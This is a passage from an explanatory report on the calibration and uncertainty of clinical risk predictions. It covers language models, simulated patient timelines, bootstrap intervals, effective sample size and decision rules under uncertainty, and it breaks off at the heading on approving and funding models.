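Researchers can also read the probability of the next word directly. They end the prompt with a question answered A for yes or B for no, and compare the probabilities the model gives the two letters. If A gets 0.06 and B gets 0.14, the probability of "yes" is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. *ViSTA* (2026), which tests models that read charts of patients' measurements, points out that nobody has fitted such probabilities to clinical outcomes or to how common the event is. A model may simply favour one answer, which can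 push the probabilities to extremes.

The remaining way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so the replies vary. If 30 of 100 replies are "yes", the estimate is 30%. But this measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong.

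Training on text produces a kind of calibration. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that training should bring the probability a model gives to a set of texts close to the frequency of those texts in the training data. But a model with no knowledge of the language could pass that test by giving every text the same probability. Medical writing also overrepresents unusual and serious cases, so even a model that matched the text perfectly would not match how often conditions occur among a hospital's patients.

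### Tests against outcomes and doctors' estimates

In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025), Gao, Myers and colleagues turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 American hospital patients into sentences. They asked two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Doctors had determined the true diagnoses from the charts. For comparison, the researchers trained XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, on the same measurements.

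The table shows the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies when patients are grouped into bands of predicted risk. The percentages in the headings are the shares of patients with each diagnosis.

| Source of the probability | Sepsis (43%) | Irregular heartbeat (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral, next-word probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
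| Mistral, stated percentage | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama3, next-word probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama3, stated percentage | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The next-word errors for sepsis were low only because the next-word probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, whatever the patient's condition, and sepsis was the diagnosis whose frequency was closest to a third. The average AUC was 0.50 for next-word probabilities and 0.51 for stated percentages, so neither ranked patients better than chance. The stated percentages were also unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, Llama3's error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01.

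These two models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones rank patients better. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b reached an AUC of 0.70 with a prompt alone, but its calibration error was 0.127. Training a small set of added weights on clinical events with known outcomes raised the AUC to 0.80 and cut the calibration error to 0.040. It also lowered the Brier score from 0.199 to 0.145, slightly better than GPT-5 on the same test. Much of the miscalibration therefore came from a lack of outcome data in training, and developers can supply that data.

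Recalibration can also help without retraining. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* compared the two types of model on small sets of patients with sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia. The language models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and their Brier scores were very poor. After recalibration, their scores were comparable to those of the best conventional models. However, one recalibration method, Platt scaling, squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range and lowered net benefit for two of the three diseases.

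Some language models are fairly well calibrated without any fitting. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested one on patients with a brain haemorrhage, about 30% of whom later developed a dangerous shortage of blood flow to the brain. The calibration slope was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the phase of the illness, but these estimates are imprecise, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.18 in the first phase. In the last phase the predictions were somewhat too high, and a predicted risk of 40% corresponded to an observed rate of about 32%. The Brier score was 0.18 to 0.19, while predicting 30% for every patient would have scored 0.21.

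A language model can estimate probabilities better than doctors and still be far off. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared 553 clinicians with GPT-4 on five written cases, putting each case to GPT-4 100 times. In the pneumonia case, the reference probability before any test was 25% to 42%, but the clinicians' median estimate was 80% and GPT-4's was 72%. After a negative test, the reference fell to 10% to 19%, the clinicians' median to 50% and GPT-4's to 25%. GPT-4 had the smaller average error in all five cases, both before testing and after a negative result, probably because its answers varied less. But repeated answers can agree closely on a wrong number, as in the pneumonia case, where half of GPT-4's pre-test estimates were between 69% and 78%.

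### Leaving the calculation to another model

Calibration still needs checking when a language model only handles the text and a conventional model calculates the risk. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes such a system for appendicitis in children. In patients from Regensburg its AUC was 0.98, but its calibration slope was 0.51, so a predicted 5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 17%, and a predicted 95% to about 81%. Logistic recalibration improved the agreement there and in a second group from Düsseldorf.

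A language model can also distort a sound estimate when rewriting it. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents that expressed varying degrees of doubt about diagnoses. With ordinary prompts, each kept the original degree of doubt less than half the time. About two in five of the diagnoses that remained after rewriting were stated as definite. A doctor who reads only the summary would see a point prediction where the original author wrote "possible".

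### Simulating a patient's future

Event-sequence models treat a medical record as a list of coded events in time order, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and admissions. The model learns to predict the next event from those before it. To make a forecast, it draws the next event at random from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats until the simulation covers the forecast period, such as the next 30 days. Repeated runs give many possible futures. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) gives the example of a patient who returns to hospital in 60 of 100 simulated futures, for a predicted risk of 60%.

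Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, learned from 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank research study. It covers more than 1,000 diseases and death. It also gives a daily rate for each disease, which converts directly into a risk over a short period:

risk within a year = 1 − exp(−365.25 × daily rate)

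Simulation is needed for longer forecasts, because each new illness changes the rates of the others.

Epic, which made the sepsis model, trained the Comet family of models on data from 118 million patients (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*). Comet's successor adds children and recorded deaths (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026, *Curiosity-0826-4B*). *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Tokyo Hospital model that runs 256 simulations of each patient's next seven days.

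| Model | Patients in the test | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | UK Biobank volunteers left out of training | Diseases and death, by five-year age group | Predicted rates close to observed rates |
| Comet | Patients left out of training, from the same health systems | Number of office, emergency and hospital visits within a year | Good calibration, better in larger models |
| Tokyo model | 7,907 patients admitted in 2023 to the hospital where it was trained | Discharge, death, three treatments and three abnormal blood results | Observed and expected events nearly equal; abnormal results slightly overestimated |
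| Curiosity-0826-4B | Adults in hospices, hospitals and clinics | Recorded death within 3 days to 1 year | AUC from 0.82 to 0.94; individual calibration not established |

The Tokyo result is the strongest evidence of calibration among these, because the researchers trained on records up to 2022, tested on records from 2023 and did not recalibrate. The judgement in the last row is Epic's own. Nagarathnam and colleagues plot calibration curves for death, but say that tests on past records do not establish that the simulated shares are calibrated risks for individuals.

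Epic's models rank patients well. For readmission within 30 days, Curiosity-0826-4B had an AUC of 0.80 in adults, compared with 0.72 for a model trained just for that task. In children, the AUC ranged from 0.72 in newborns to 0.85 at ages 2 to 5. But in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a sequence model that ranked patients better than XGBoost and logistic regression was no better calibrated than they were after Platt scaling.

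### Errors that come from simulating

Estimating risk as the share of simulated futures in which an event occurs adds sampling noise. If a patient's risk under the model is exactly 10%, an estimate from 60 simulations, the number Epic used for deaths and new diseases, will usually fall between 3% and 18%. More than half of patients with a 1% risk would get a predicted risk of 0%. This noise spreads the predictions out, which lowers the calibration slope. Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of simulations and began to level off at about 64. Predictions of rare new diseases were the most sensitive to the number of simulations. Chandak, Kondas and colleagues avoid this noise in *EveryQuery* by training a model to estimate the probability of a given event in a given period directly, without simulating futures.

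Discarding unfinished simulations causes a different error. Epic's models can generate only a limited number of events in each simulation, and a simulation of a patient with a busy record may reach that limit before the simulated period ends. If the outcome has not occurred by then, the researchers extend the simulation several times and discard it if it is still unfinished. For example, if 10 of 100 simulations contain a death, 70 reach the end without one and 20 remain unfinished, the reported risk is 10 / 80 = 12.5%, but completing all 100 could have given anything from 10% to 30%. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that discarding mostly affects long forecasts and patients with many recorded events, who are often the sickest.

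The models also learn how hospitals keep records. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, notes that a patient's later records reflect more than biology. Epic's data can miss deaths at home. If a fifth of deaths go unrecorded, a model that predicts an 8% risk of death can match the records perfectly when 10% of the patients actually die. In Delphi-2M, the predicted rate of septicaemia, a blood infection that doctors mostly diagnose in hospital, is eight times as high in people who have any other hospital data as in people with none. Some of that difference reflects real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute part of such patterns to gaps in the volunteers' records.

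### What the spread of futures adds

An ordinary model predicts one outcome, such as whether a patient will return within 30 days. One set of simulated futures can show how likely a return is, when it might happen and whether the patient might die first. It could also give a hospital the range of days on which a patient might leave, which nH Predict's estimate of 16.6 days did not show. Researchers do not always keep this information. To test length-of-stay predictions, Nagarathnam and colleagues ran 20 simulations per admission and reduced them to the median, which differed from the actual stay by 2.8 days on average in adults.

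The spread needs testing like any other forecast. Akagi and colleagues checked how often the length of the real timeline fell within ranges drawn from the simulated ones. At seven days, the share differed from the intended share by 1.8 percentage points on average. Timing was less reliable in *FlatASCEND* (2026). In one set of hospital records, gaps between events averaged 0.28 days in the simulations and 0.26 in reality, but in another set, which included outpatient care, they averaged 7.2 days and 15.6. If simulated events arrive twice as fast as real ones, too many fall within 30 days, and the predicted risk can be too high even when the model gets the order of events right.

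### Whether the frequencies hold elsewhere

Running more simulations makes the model's answer more precise but doesn't test whether it is right in another health system. In the most direct test, Shmatko and colleagues applied Delphi-2M unchanged to 1.93 million people in Denmark. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on British data, so its ranking of people by risk largely carried over. The predicted risks may not have, since UK Biobank volunteers are richer and better educated than the general population and have less disease.

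Epic trained its models on data from hundreds of health systems, which should help. But it chose its test patients at random from the same systems and years, so the results do not show how the models would perform in an unfamiliar hospital or a later year. Epic's first sepsis model also performed much worse in Michigan than Epic had reported in its own documents. A Stanford HAI article calls for tests on fundamentally different patients and for reports on calibration, rare events, unfinished timelines and reliance on administrative codes. Nigam Shah, one of the article's three contributors, is also an author of the Curiosity paper, which asks for several of the same checks.

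A hospital can recalibrate a miscalibrated simulated risk like any other prediction, but this corrects only that number and leaves the simulated futures unchanged. If 30 of 100 simulated futures contain a readmission and recalibration lowers the risk to 15%, the dates, costs and complications that staff read from those futures would still describe a patient with a 30% risk.

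## How uncertain is the risk estimate for one patient?

Recalibration can make predicted risks right on average for a group of patients, but one patient's predicted risk may still depend heavily on which patients the developers studied and how they built the model. The CRASH tool's interval, from 47.7% to 69.3%, accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of patients.

Barreñada and colleagues sort estimate uncertainty by its cause:

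- Sampling: a different set of patients from the same population would have given the model different weights.
- Modelling choices: developers pick the type of model, the predictors and the way to handle each one, and another team could reasonably pick differently.
- Applicability: hospitals differ in how staff measure things and in which patients they see, so a model built in one place may not suit a patient in another.

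Only sampling uncertainty reliably shrinks as developers add patients. A huge dataset with careless records may even increase the uncertainty from measurement.

Pate and colleagues calculated from their cardiovascular models that modelling choices, mainly whether to include the calendar year, could lead doctors to wrongly class up to 3.8 million people in England as needing a statin.

### Rebuilding the model many times

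Developers can rarely recruit a second sample, but they can imitate one with a method called the bootstrap. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend it for every new model. For one patient it works as follows:

1. Build the model from the original *n* patients and record its prediction for this patient.
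2. Draw *n* patients at random from the same data, putting each one back after the draw. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole model-building process on the new sample.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of the same patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. Sort the predictions and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

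Suppose a model predicts a patient's readmission risk from the readmission rate among 20 similar patients. If 6 of them were readmitted, it predicts 30%. Repeatedly drawing 20 patients from this group, with replacement, usually gives between 2 and 10 who were readmitted, so the interval around the prediction runs from 10% to 50%.

Step 3 has to include every decision that the data influenced, such as which predictors to keep. Riley and Collins cite an early study in which intervals from the full bootstrap were markedly wider than those from the final formula alone. Ordinary regression also has a quicker formula for the interval, and Bayesian methods produce an interval as part of fitting the model. The bootstrap is slower, but it works with almost any kind of model.

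None of these methods can correct a miscalibrated model. If developers built a readmission model in a hospital where twice as many patients return as here, every rebuilt model would overestimate risk here. The interval could be narrow and centred on 60% for a patient whose risk here is 30%.

### Heart attack models from 40,830 patients and from 500

Riley and colleagues built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, once from 40,830 trial patients, of whom 2,851 died, and once from a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died. They then used the bootstrap to rebuild each version 10,000 times and compared the predictions for the same five patients. In the version from 500 patients, one person had a predicted risk of 24% with an interval from about 8% to 58%, so a doctor could not tell whether that person's risk was fairly low or very high.

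A model's AUC can stay stable while its predictions for individual patients vary widely, because the AUC summarises how well the model ranks all patients. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) reports, for the same data, an AUC of 0.82 for the model built from 500 patients and 0.80 for the model built from all 40,830. Yet for someone with a predicted risk of 20%, the rebuilt models gave risks from about 0% to 80% with 500 patients, compared with 15% to 25% with the full data. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, some patients with a prediction of 20% would have had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in a rebuilt model.

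Calculating these intervals requires the data used to build the model, which a doctor using a finished tool seldom has. A study that tests the tool on new patients offers a partial substitute, because its calibration curve also has an interval. Riley and colleagues give such an interval for the breast cancer model that underestimated risk. Among women with a predicted risk of 80%, the true rate was probably between 78% and 100%. Among those with a predicted risk of 20%, it was probably between 25% and 45%, which excludes the prediction. This kind of interval is less specific than a bootstrap interval, because it describes everyone with the same predicted risk, even if they differ in other ways.

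### Random starting points

Neural networks add a source of uncertainty that does not come from the patient data. Training starts from random weights and processes the patients in random order, so a developer who trains the same network twice on the same data gets two different models. Logistic regression fitted by the standard method gives the same model every time.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured this effect on the same heart attack data. They compared logistic regression (9 parameters) with a neural network (34,381 parameters). They retrained the models 100 times on samples of 500 or 5,000 patients and predicted risks for 10,000 others. One set of runs changed the training patients, and another changed only the random starting point and training order.

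For the large networks, changing only the random elements moved a patient's predicted risk about as much as replacing all the training patients. The networks performed about as well overall as logistic regression, but their predictions for individual patients were much less stable, particularly near decision thresholds. Averaging many models, as a random forest does with its decision trees, reduces this instability but does not remove it.

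### The ovarian cancer experiment

Barreñada and colleagues compared all their sources of uncertainty on one problem, estimating the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They set aside 100 women who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and predicted each woman's risk with a very large number of models. All the models used the same six predictors, including age, tumour size and a blood marker called CA125.

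The researchers varied four things:

- 33 ways of building the model, of which 27 were forms of logistic regression and 6 used decision trees
- 6 ways of preparing the data, which combined two measures of tumour size with three methods for missing CA125 values
- 3 hospitals that supplied the training patients, in Leuven, Malmö and Rome
- 100 random samples of training patients for each combination

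Multiplying these gives 59,400 models, and the researchers built that many with each of three sample sizes, 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. For each of the 100 women, they measured the 95% range, which is the gap between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of her predicted risks. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| What varied | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
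|---|---|---|
| Sample only, logistic regression | 22 | 4 |
| Sample only, random forest | 26 | 17 |
| Way of building the model | 22 | 18 |
| Data preparation, logistic regression | 11 | 9 |
| Training hospital, logistic regression | 15 | 11 |
| Everything | 46 | 39 |

The data preparation and hospital rows are rougher than the others because they compare only six and three models at a time. Even so, with 10,000 patients, sampling uncertainty nearly vanished for logistic regression, while total uncertainty fell only from 46 points to 39. For one woman, the predictions covered almost the whole scale from 0% to 100%.

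The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 at every sample size, whether the researchers varied everything or only the sample. They also checked how often the models disagreed about surgery at a 10% threshold. With 10,000 training patients, an average of 11% of the models put a woman on the opposite side of the threshold from the majority when everything varied, compared with 1% when only the sample varied. The maximum is 50%, when the models split evenly.

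The 39-point figure is less certain because the training patients were artificial. Each hospital had only about 1,000 real training patients, so the researchers used software to generate 100,000 similar artificial patients per hospital. The women in the test were real. Repeating the experiment with samples of 400 real training patients gave the same average range as with artificial ones, 46 points, but there were too few real patients to repeat it with samples of 10,000.

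The choice of scenarios matters more. Every scenario counted equally, including some that used methods statisticians advise against, such as splitting age into two groups at the median. Some of the models were poor. With 10,000 training patients, the AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models had a lower net benefit than operating on every woman. The researchers also did not recalibrate the models from Malmö and Rome for Leuven, although 23% of the tumours in Malmö were malignant, compared with 51% in Rome and 37% in Leuven. The uncertainty would therefore be smaller than 39 points at a hospital that had tested and recalibrated its model.

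Other choices lowered the estimate of uncertainty. All the models used the same six predictors, so the experiment left out the reference class problem, and its three hospitals cannot represent every place where a doctor might use such a model. Barreñada and colleagues think that on balance they underestimated the uncertainty. The total is debatable, but the experiment shows convincingly that an interval based on sampling uncertainty alone can be far too narrow.

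### How many similar patients an estimate is worth

An interval is hard to judge without some sense of the evidence behind it. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express the sampling uncertainty as a number of patients. Imagine that a doctor estimated a patient's risk *p* by finding *N* people with the same characteristics and counting how many had the outcome. The estimate would vary from one group of *N* people to the next, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*. The effective sample size is the *N* at which this variance equals the variance of the model's prediction:

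effective sample size = *p*(1 − *p*) / variance of the predicted risk

The variance can be estimated with the bootstrap. For the heart attack patient with a predicted risk of 24% and an interval from 8% to 58%, the formula gives about 11. The model was developed on 500 patients, but its prediction for this person is about as precise as the event rate observed in 11 similar patients. For the CRASH patient, the formula gives about 80, although that model was developed on 10,008 patients.

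Thomassen and colleagues fitted five kinds of model to 23,034 American patients from the heart attack trial and tested them on patients from other countries. The AUCs were all 0.82 or 0.83.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (regression that shrinks its weights) | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
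| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

Half of the random forest's predictions were no more precise than a proportion calculated from four patients. A 7% risk estimated from four patients has a typical sampling error of about 13 percentage points. But the researchers used the random forest's default settings to save computing time, and the choice of settings can matter a great deal. Riley and Collins built a random forest with default settings on data from 752 heart attack patients, and its predictions changed by an average of 4.7 percentage points when they rebuilt it. Limiting the depth of its trees cut the average change to 1.9 points, the same as for a form of regression. Holding back 300 of the patients to recalibrate the forest raised the average change to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients were left to build it.

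The ordinary bootstrap can also mislead for machine learning models. In simulations where Thomassen and colleagues could calculate the correct value, it greatly overestimated the effective sample size for random forests and underestimated it for neural networks. A version that simulates new outcomes from the fitted model did better for all five kinds of model. Developers can save the few hundred rebuilt models alongside the main one so that the tool can calculate the effective sample size for each new patient.

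A model can have a large effective sample size and still be wrong. A model that gave everyone the average risk would have an effective sample size of 23,034, the full number of patients, but it could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Logistic regression has large effective sample sizes partly because it assumes a simple relationship between the predictors and the risk. For some patients at very low risk, its effective sample size exceeded the number of patients in the data, reaching 63,125. If the assumed relationship is wrong for those patients, their predictions will be stable but inaccurate.

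Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that their risk estimate is effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age, sex and disease stage. They expect this might prompt useful questions, such as whether any of those people were women when the model does not include sex.

### How many patients a developer needs

Until recently, methods for choosing a sample size aimed to get the overall risk right and limit overfitting. They did not ensure precise predictions for individuals. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, address this for models based on logistic regression. Developers list the main predictors, describe how common each combination is, and assume a formula that links the predictors to risk, often one from an older model. The variance of a patient's predicted log odds is then

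variance = *C* / *n*

where *n* is the number of patients and *C* depends on the patient's characteristics. *C* is large for unusual combinations. The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(*C* / *n*) on either side of the log odds, so halving its width takes about four times as many patients.

The first example is a model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, with three predictors: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and an earlier ulcer or amputation. About 2% of patients have all three, and their risk is 49%. The older method requires 453 patients, which would give this group an interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to 10 percentage points or less would require 9,126 patients.

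Whether the extra patients are worth recruiting depends on the decision threshold. If doctors offer preventive treatment above a risk of 6%, an interval from 28% to 70% does not affect the decision, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 patients adequate. With a threshold of 20%, the decision would be uncertain for some patients, including those whose true risk is 13%. Narrowing their interval to 15 percentage points would take about 1,224 patients.

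A model for kidney injury in intensive care needs more data because it has nine predictors. The older method requires 511 patients, which would give intervals averaging 17 percentage points wide. A patient with a true risk of 20% would typically have an interval from 10% to 40%. Using all 20,413 available patients would cut the average width to 2.7 points.

The average interval width can hide large differences between groups. When Riley and colleagues added ethnicity to the kidney model, the older method gave a required sample size of 795 patients. With that many patients, the average interval was 13 points wide for white patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the data. Without ethnicity in the model, the widths were about equal, but only because the simpler model assumes that patients who differ in ethnicity alone have the same risk. Equal widths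 therefore don't make it fairer. If the assumption is false, the intervals for the smaller groups are narrow but centred on the wrong risk.

A companion paper with the same title, also by Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), extends the method to events that happen over time. For the five-year risk of breast cancer recurrence, the older method requires 355 women. Keeping the interval no wider than 20 percentage points for all women with a true risk of 30% or lower, whose choice about chemotherapy is most sensitive to the estimate, would require about 920.

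Both papers deal only with sampling uncertainty and with regression. Machine learning models generally need more patients for the same stability, and no simple formula gives the number. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) introduces pmsims, software that estimates it by simulation. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead uses resampling during training to make predictions steadier. It fits a single model because an average of many models is harder to interpret.

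### An interval for the risk is not an interval for the outcome

Suppose a tool gives a heart attack patient a 20% risk of death, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 25%. The interval estimates the proportion of similar patients who will die. If developers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true proportion. But this patient's outcome will be either 1 (death) or 0 (survival), and both values lie outside the interval.

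A 95% interval for the outcome would have to contain what happens to at least 95 of every 100 such patients. For any risk between 5% and 95%, it must include both outcomes, as with conformal sets, so it runs from 0 to 1.

People have confused the two in disputes over tools that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Critics argued against applying group rates to individuals because the intervals for single offenders were very wide. But a perfect tool would have intervals just as wide, so their width doesn't show how good a tool is.

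The lung cancer patient's range of 34 days to 22 months is also an interval for the outcome, the time of death. It comes from a single estimated survival curve, so if that curve is uncertain, an interval that accounts for the uncertainty has to be wider.

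## Should uncertainty about the estimate change the decision?

Suppose a nurse has two patients, each with a 30% predicted risk of readmission, but the interval around the estimate runs from 29% to 31% for one and from 10% to 50% for the other. There is a serious case for treating the two patients the same way and never showing the nurse the intervals. Riley and colleagues cite an article by Kattan and a later textbook by Gerds and Kattan as arguing against presenting them. On this view, a doctor who says that 30 of 100 similar patients will be readmitted has already said that the outcome is uncertain, and describing the uncertainty in the estimate as well may only complicate the conversation.

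### Why only the average risk matters

The strength of the case comes from the formula behind the decision threshold. With B and H again standing for the benefit and harm of treatment, the expected gain from treating at risk *p* is

gain = *p*B − (1 − *p*)H = (B + H)(*p* − *t*)

where *t* is the threshold. Plotted against *p*, this is a straight line, so the average gain over a range of plausible risks equals the gain at the average risk. The width of the range drops out.

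At the 20% threshold for phone calls, reaching one patient who would return is worth making four needless calls. Measured in needless calls, phoning a patient whose risk is known to be 30% has a net benefit of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5. If the second patient's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, phoning loses 0.5 in the first case and gains 1.5 in the second, so the average net benefit is also 0.5.

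Cautious rules that use the interval can lead to worse decisions. If nurses phoned only patients whose whole interval lay above 20%, they would skip the second patient and others like them. On average, 30 of every 100 such patients return. Skipping all 100 would avoid 70 needless calls but miss those 30 patients, which is as bad as making 120 needless calls.

The argument assumes that the tool reports the average of the plausible risks, that the nurse must decide now, and that averaging over unknown risks is the right way to choose.

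### When the tool's number is not the average

Most regression tools calculate risk from the single best set of weights, and the result may differ from the average risk over all plausible sets of weights. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's formula gives 5.1%, so he should have the biopsy. But when they rebuilt the model many times with the bootstrap, his average predicted risk was 4.7%, so he should not have it.

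The example is correct, but the choice makes little difference. A 5% threshold means that finding a cancer is worth 19 needless biopsies. If his risk is 4.7%, the expected loss from having the biopsy is 20 × (0.05 − 0.047) = 0.06 of the harm of a needless one. A small correction can reverse the decision only when the risk is near the threshold, where the two options are almost equally good.

The correction also depends on how the developers calculate the spread. Half of the rebuilt models gave this man a risk of 4.3% or less, compared with 5.1% from the original. The quicker formula for regression spreads the plausible scores evenly around the original score. At low risks, a rise in the score changes the risk more than an equal fall does, so this formula would put his average risk above 5.1%, and he would have the biopsy after all.

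The same objection is stronger when a prediction rests on very few patients. Suppose a tool gives two patients a 25% risk of readmission. One estimate comes from 1 readmission among 4 similar patients, and the other from 10 among 40. Without those data, the doctor would expect the hospital's overall rate of 14%. If that expectation deserves as much weight as data on 10 patients, the average plausible risks are

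(1.4 + 1) / (10 + 4) = 17% and (1.4 + 10) / (10 + 40) = 23%

With a threshold of 20%, nurses should phone only the second patient, although the tool showed 25% for both. The weight of 10 is a judgement, but any sensible weight pulls the first estimate closer to 14% than the second.

Barreñada and colleagues suggest that tools might start by withholding predictions whose effective sample size is below 10. The doctor would still have to decide, probably using the hospital average or a personal guess, so withholding helps only if that substitute is better than the prediction. An estimate that already combines the 4 patients with the hospital average avoids this problem.

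Developers can do this averaging inside the tool and show the nurse 17% instead of 25%, without an interval. The objection therefore shows that developers must measure the uncertainty, but not that clinicians must see it.

### When there is time for another test

If the decision can wait, the spread of possible risks affects what to do next. Suppose three men are considering a preventive drug with a treatment threshold of 10%, which means that helping one man who would have a heart attack is worth treating nine needlessly. None has had a cholesterol test, so the tool has used an average value. For each man, the test would show one of two equally likely risks. The table gives the expected gain in units of the harm of one needless treatment.

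| Risk now | Risk after the test | Gain from treating now | Gain from testing first | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5% or 17% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 11% | 10.5% or 11.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 30% | 20% or 40% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The first man gains from the test because, if the result is 5%, he can avoid a drug that is not worth taking. The other two would take the drug whatever the result. The third man's possible risks are the furthest apart, but both are above the threshold.

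Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, gives the general rule, which goes back to work by Phelps and Mushlin in 1988. Information from a test never has negative value, and it has positive value if the result could change the treatment. A doctor should order the test only if that value exceeds the test's burden. For the first man, the value of a blood test easily exceeds its burden, but an invasive test a quarter as harmful as needless treatment would only break even.

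Riley and colleagues suggest a simpler check: calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution falls on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% to 40% might be a reason to seek more information. But the split doesn't measure how much harm a wrong choice would do. If a man's risk is equally likely to be 9.9% or 10.1%, his split is as even as the first man's, but learning which it is would be worth only 0.005.

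Whether a test is worth ordering depends on how far its result could move the patient's risk, and the sampling interval that a tool such as CRASH displays does not show that. The interval's width depends on how many similar patients the developers studied, and testing the patient will not narrow it. A scan that detects cancer with known accuracy has the same expected value for two men with the same average risk, even if one has a much wider interval, because each is equally likely to have cancer.

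### Choosing without averaging

To average over the plausible risks, a doctor needs some view of how likely each one is. Manski argues that doctors often lack such a view, and that a credible answer to a patient's question may be only a range, such as "20 to 40 percent". Such ranges can arise when a tool leaves out information that the doctor has. Manski notes that an American heart risk calculator omits exercise, obesity and job stress.

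Suppose a calculator gives a man a ten-year risk of 10%, the rate among men with the same recorded details. Half of those men exercise regularly, and so does he. The overall rate would be 10% if the men who exercise had no events and the others had a risk of 20%, or the other way round. On these facts alone, his risk could be anything from 0% to 20%. If the doctor assumes that exercise does not raise the risk, the range narrows to 0% to 10%. Manski derives bounds on life expectancy in the same way, from figures that do not separate people with and without high blood pressure.

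If the threshold for a drug is 7%, the doctor cannot know whether treating is better. Manski describes three rules for choosing:

| Rule | Acts as if the risk were | Drug at a 7% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | the doctor's own average of the plausible risks | depends on the doctor |
| Maximin: make the worst possible result as good as possible | the top of the range, 10% | yes |
| Minimax regret: make the largest possible mistake as small as possible | the midpoint, 5% | no |

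The midpoint rule follows from the formula for the gain. If the risk lies between L and U, treating loses at most (B + H)(*t* − L), when the risk is L, and not treating loses at most (B + H)(U − *t*), when the risk is U. Treating therefore has the smaller maximum loss when (L + U) / 2 is above *t*. For the man who exercises, L is 7 percentage points below *t* and U is only 3 points above it, so not treating has the smaller maximum loss.

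Manski says there are several reasonable ways to choose under this kind of uncertainty, but no uniquely optimal one. He accepts that averaging is compelling for anyone who can give a credible probability to each possible risk. In that case, minimax regret can do badly. Riley and colleagues describe a man with a predicted prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. The midpoint is 5.05%, so at a threshold of 5% minimax regret recommends a biopsy. If 0.5% is right on average, biopsies on 1,000 such men would find 5 cancers and 995 would be needless, but at that threshold 5 cancers justify only 95 needless biopsies. The recommendation also depends on the arbitrary choice of interval level, since a 90% interval would probably end below 10% and reverse it.

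Averaging is the better rule for sampling uncertainty because the bootstrap shows which risks are more plausible. Minimax regret is easier to defend for the doubts that Barreñada and colleagues call hardly quantifiable, such as whether a model built elsewhere suits this hospital.

The rule gives a different answer for a whole population. A health planner who follows it would treat a randomly chosen share of a group of similar patients, which a doctor with one patient cannot do. For men with a risk between 0% and 10% and a threshold of 7%, the planner would treat 30%. The largest possible mistake is then 2.1 percentage points per man, compared with 3 if nobody gets the drug. Manski adds that this split works as a randomised experiment, so the planner would learn which treatment is better.

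### Approving and funding a model

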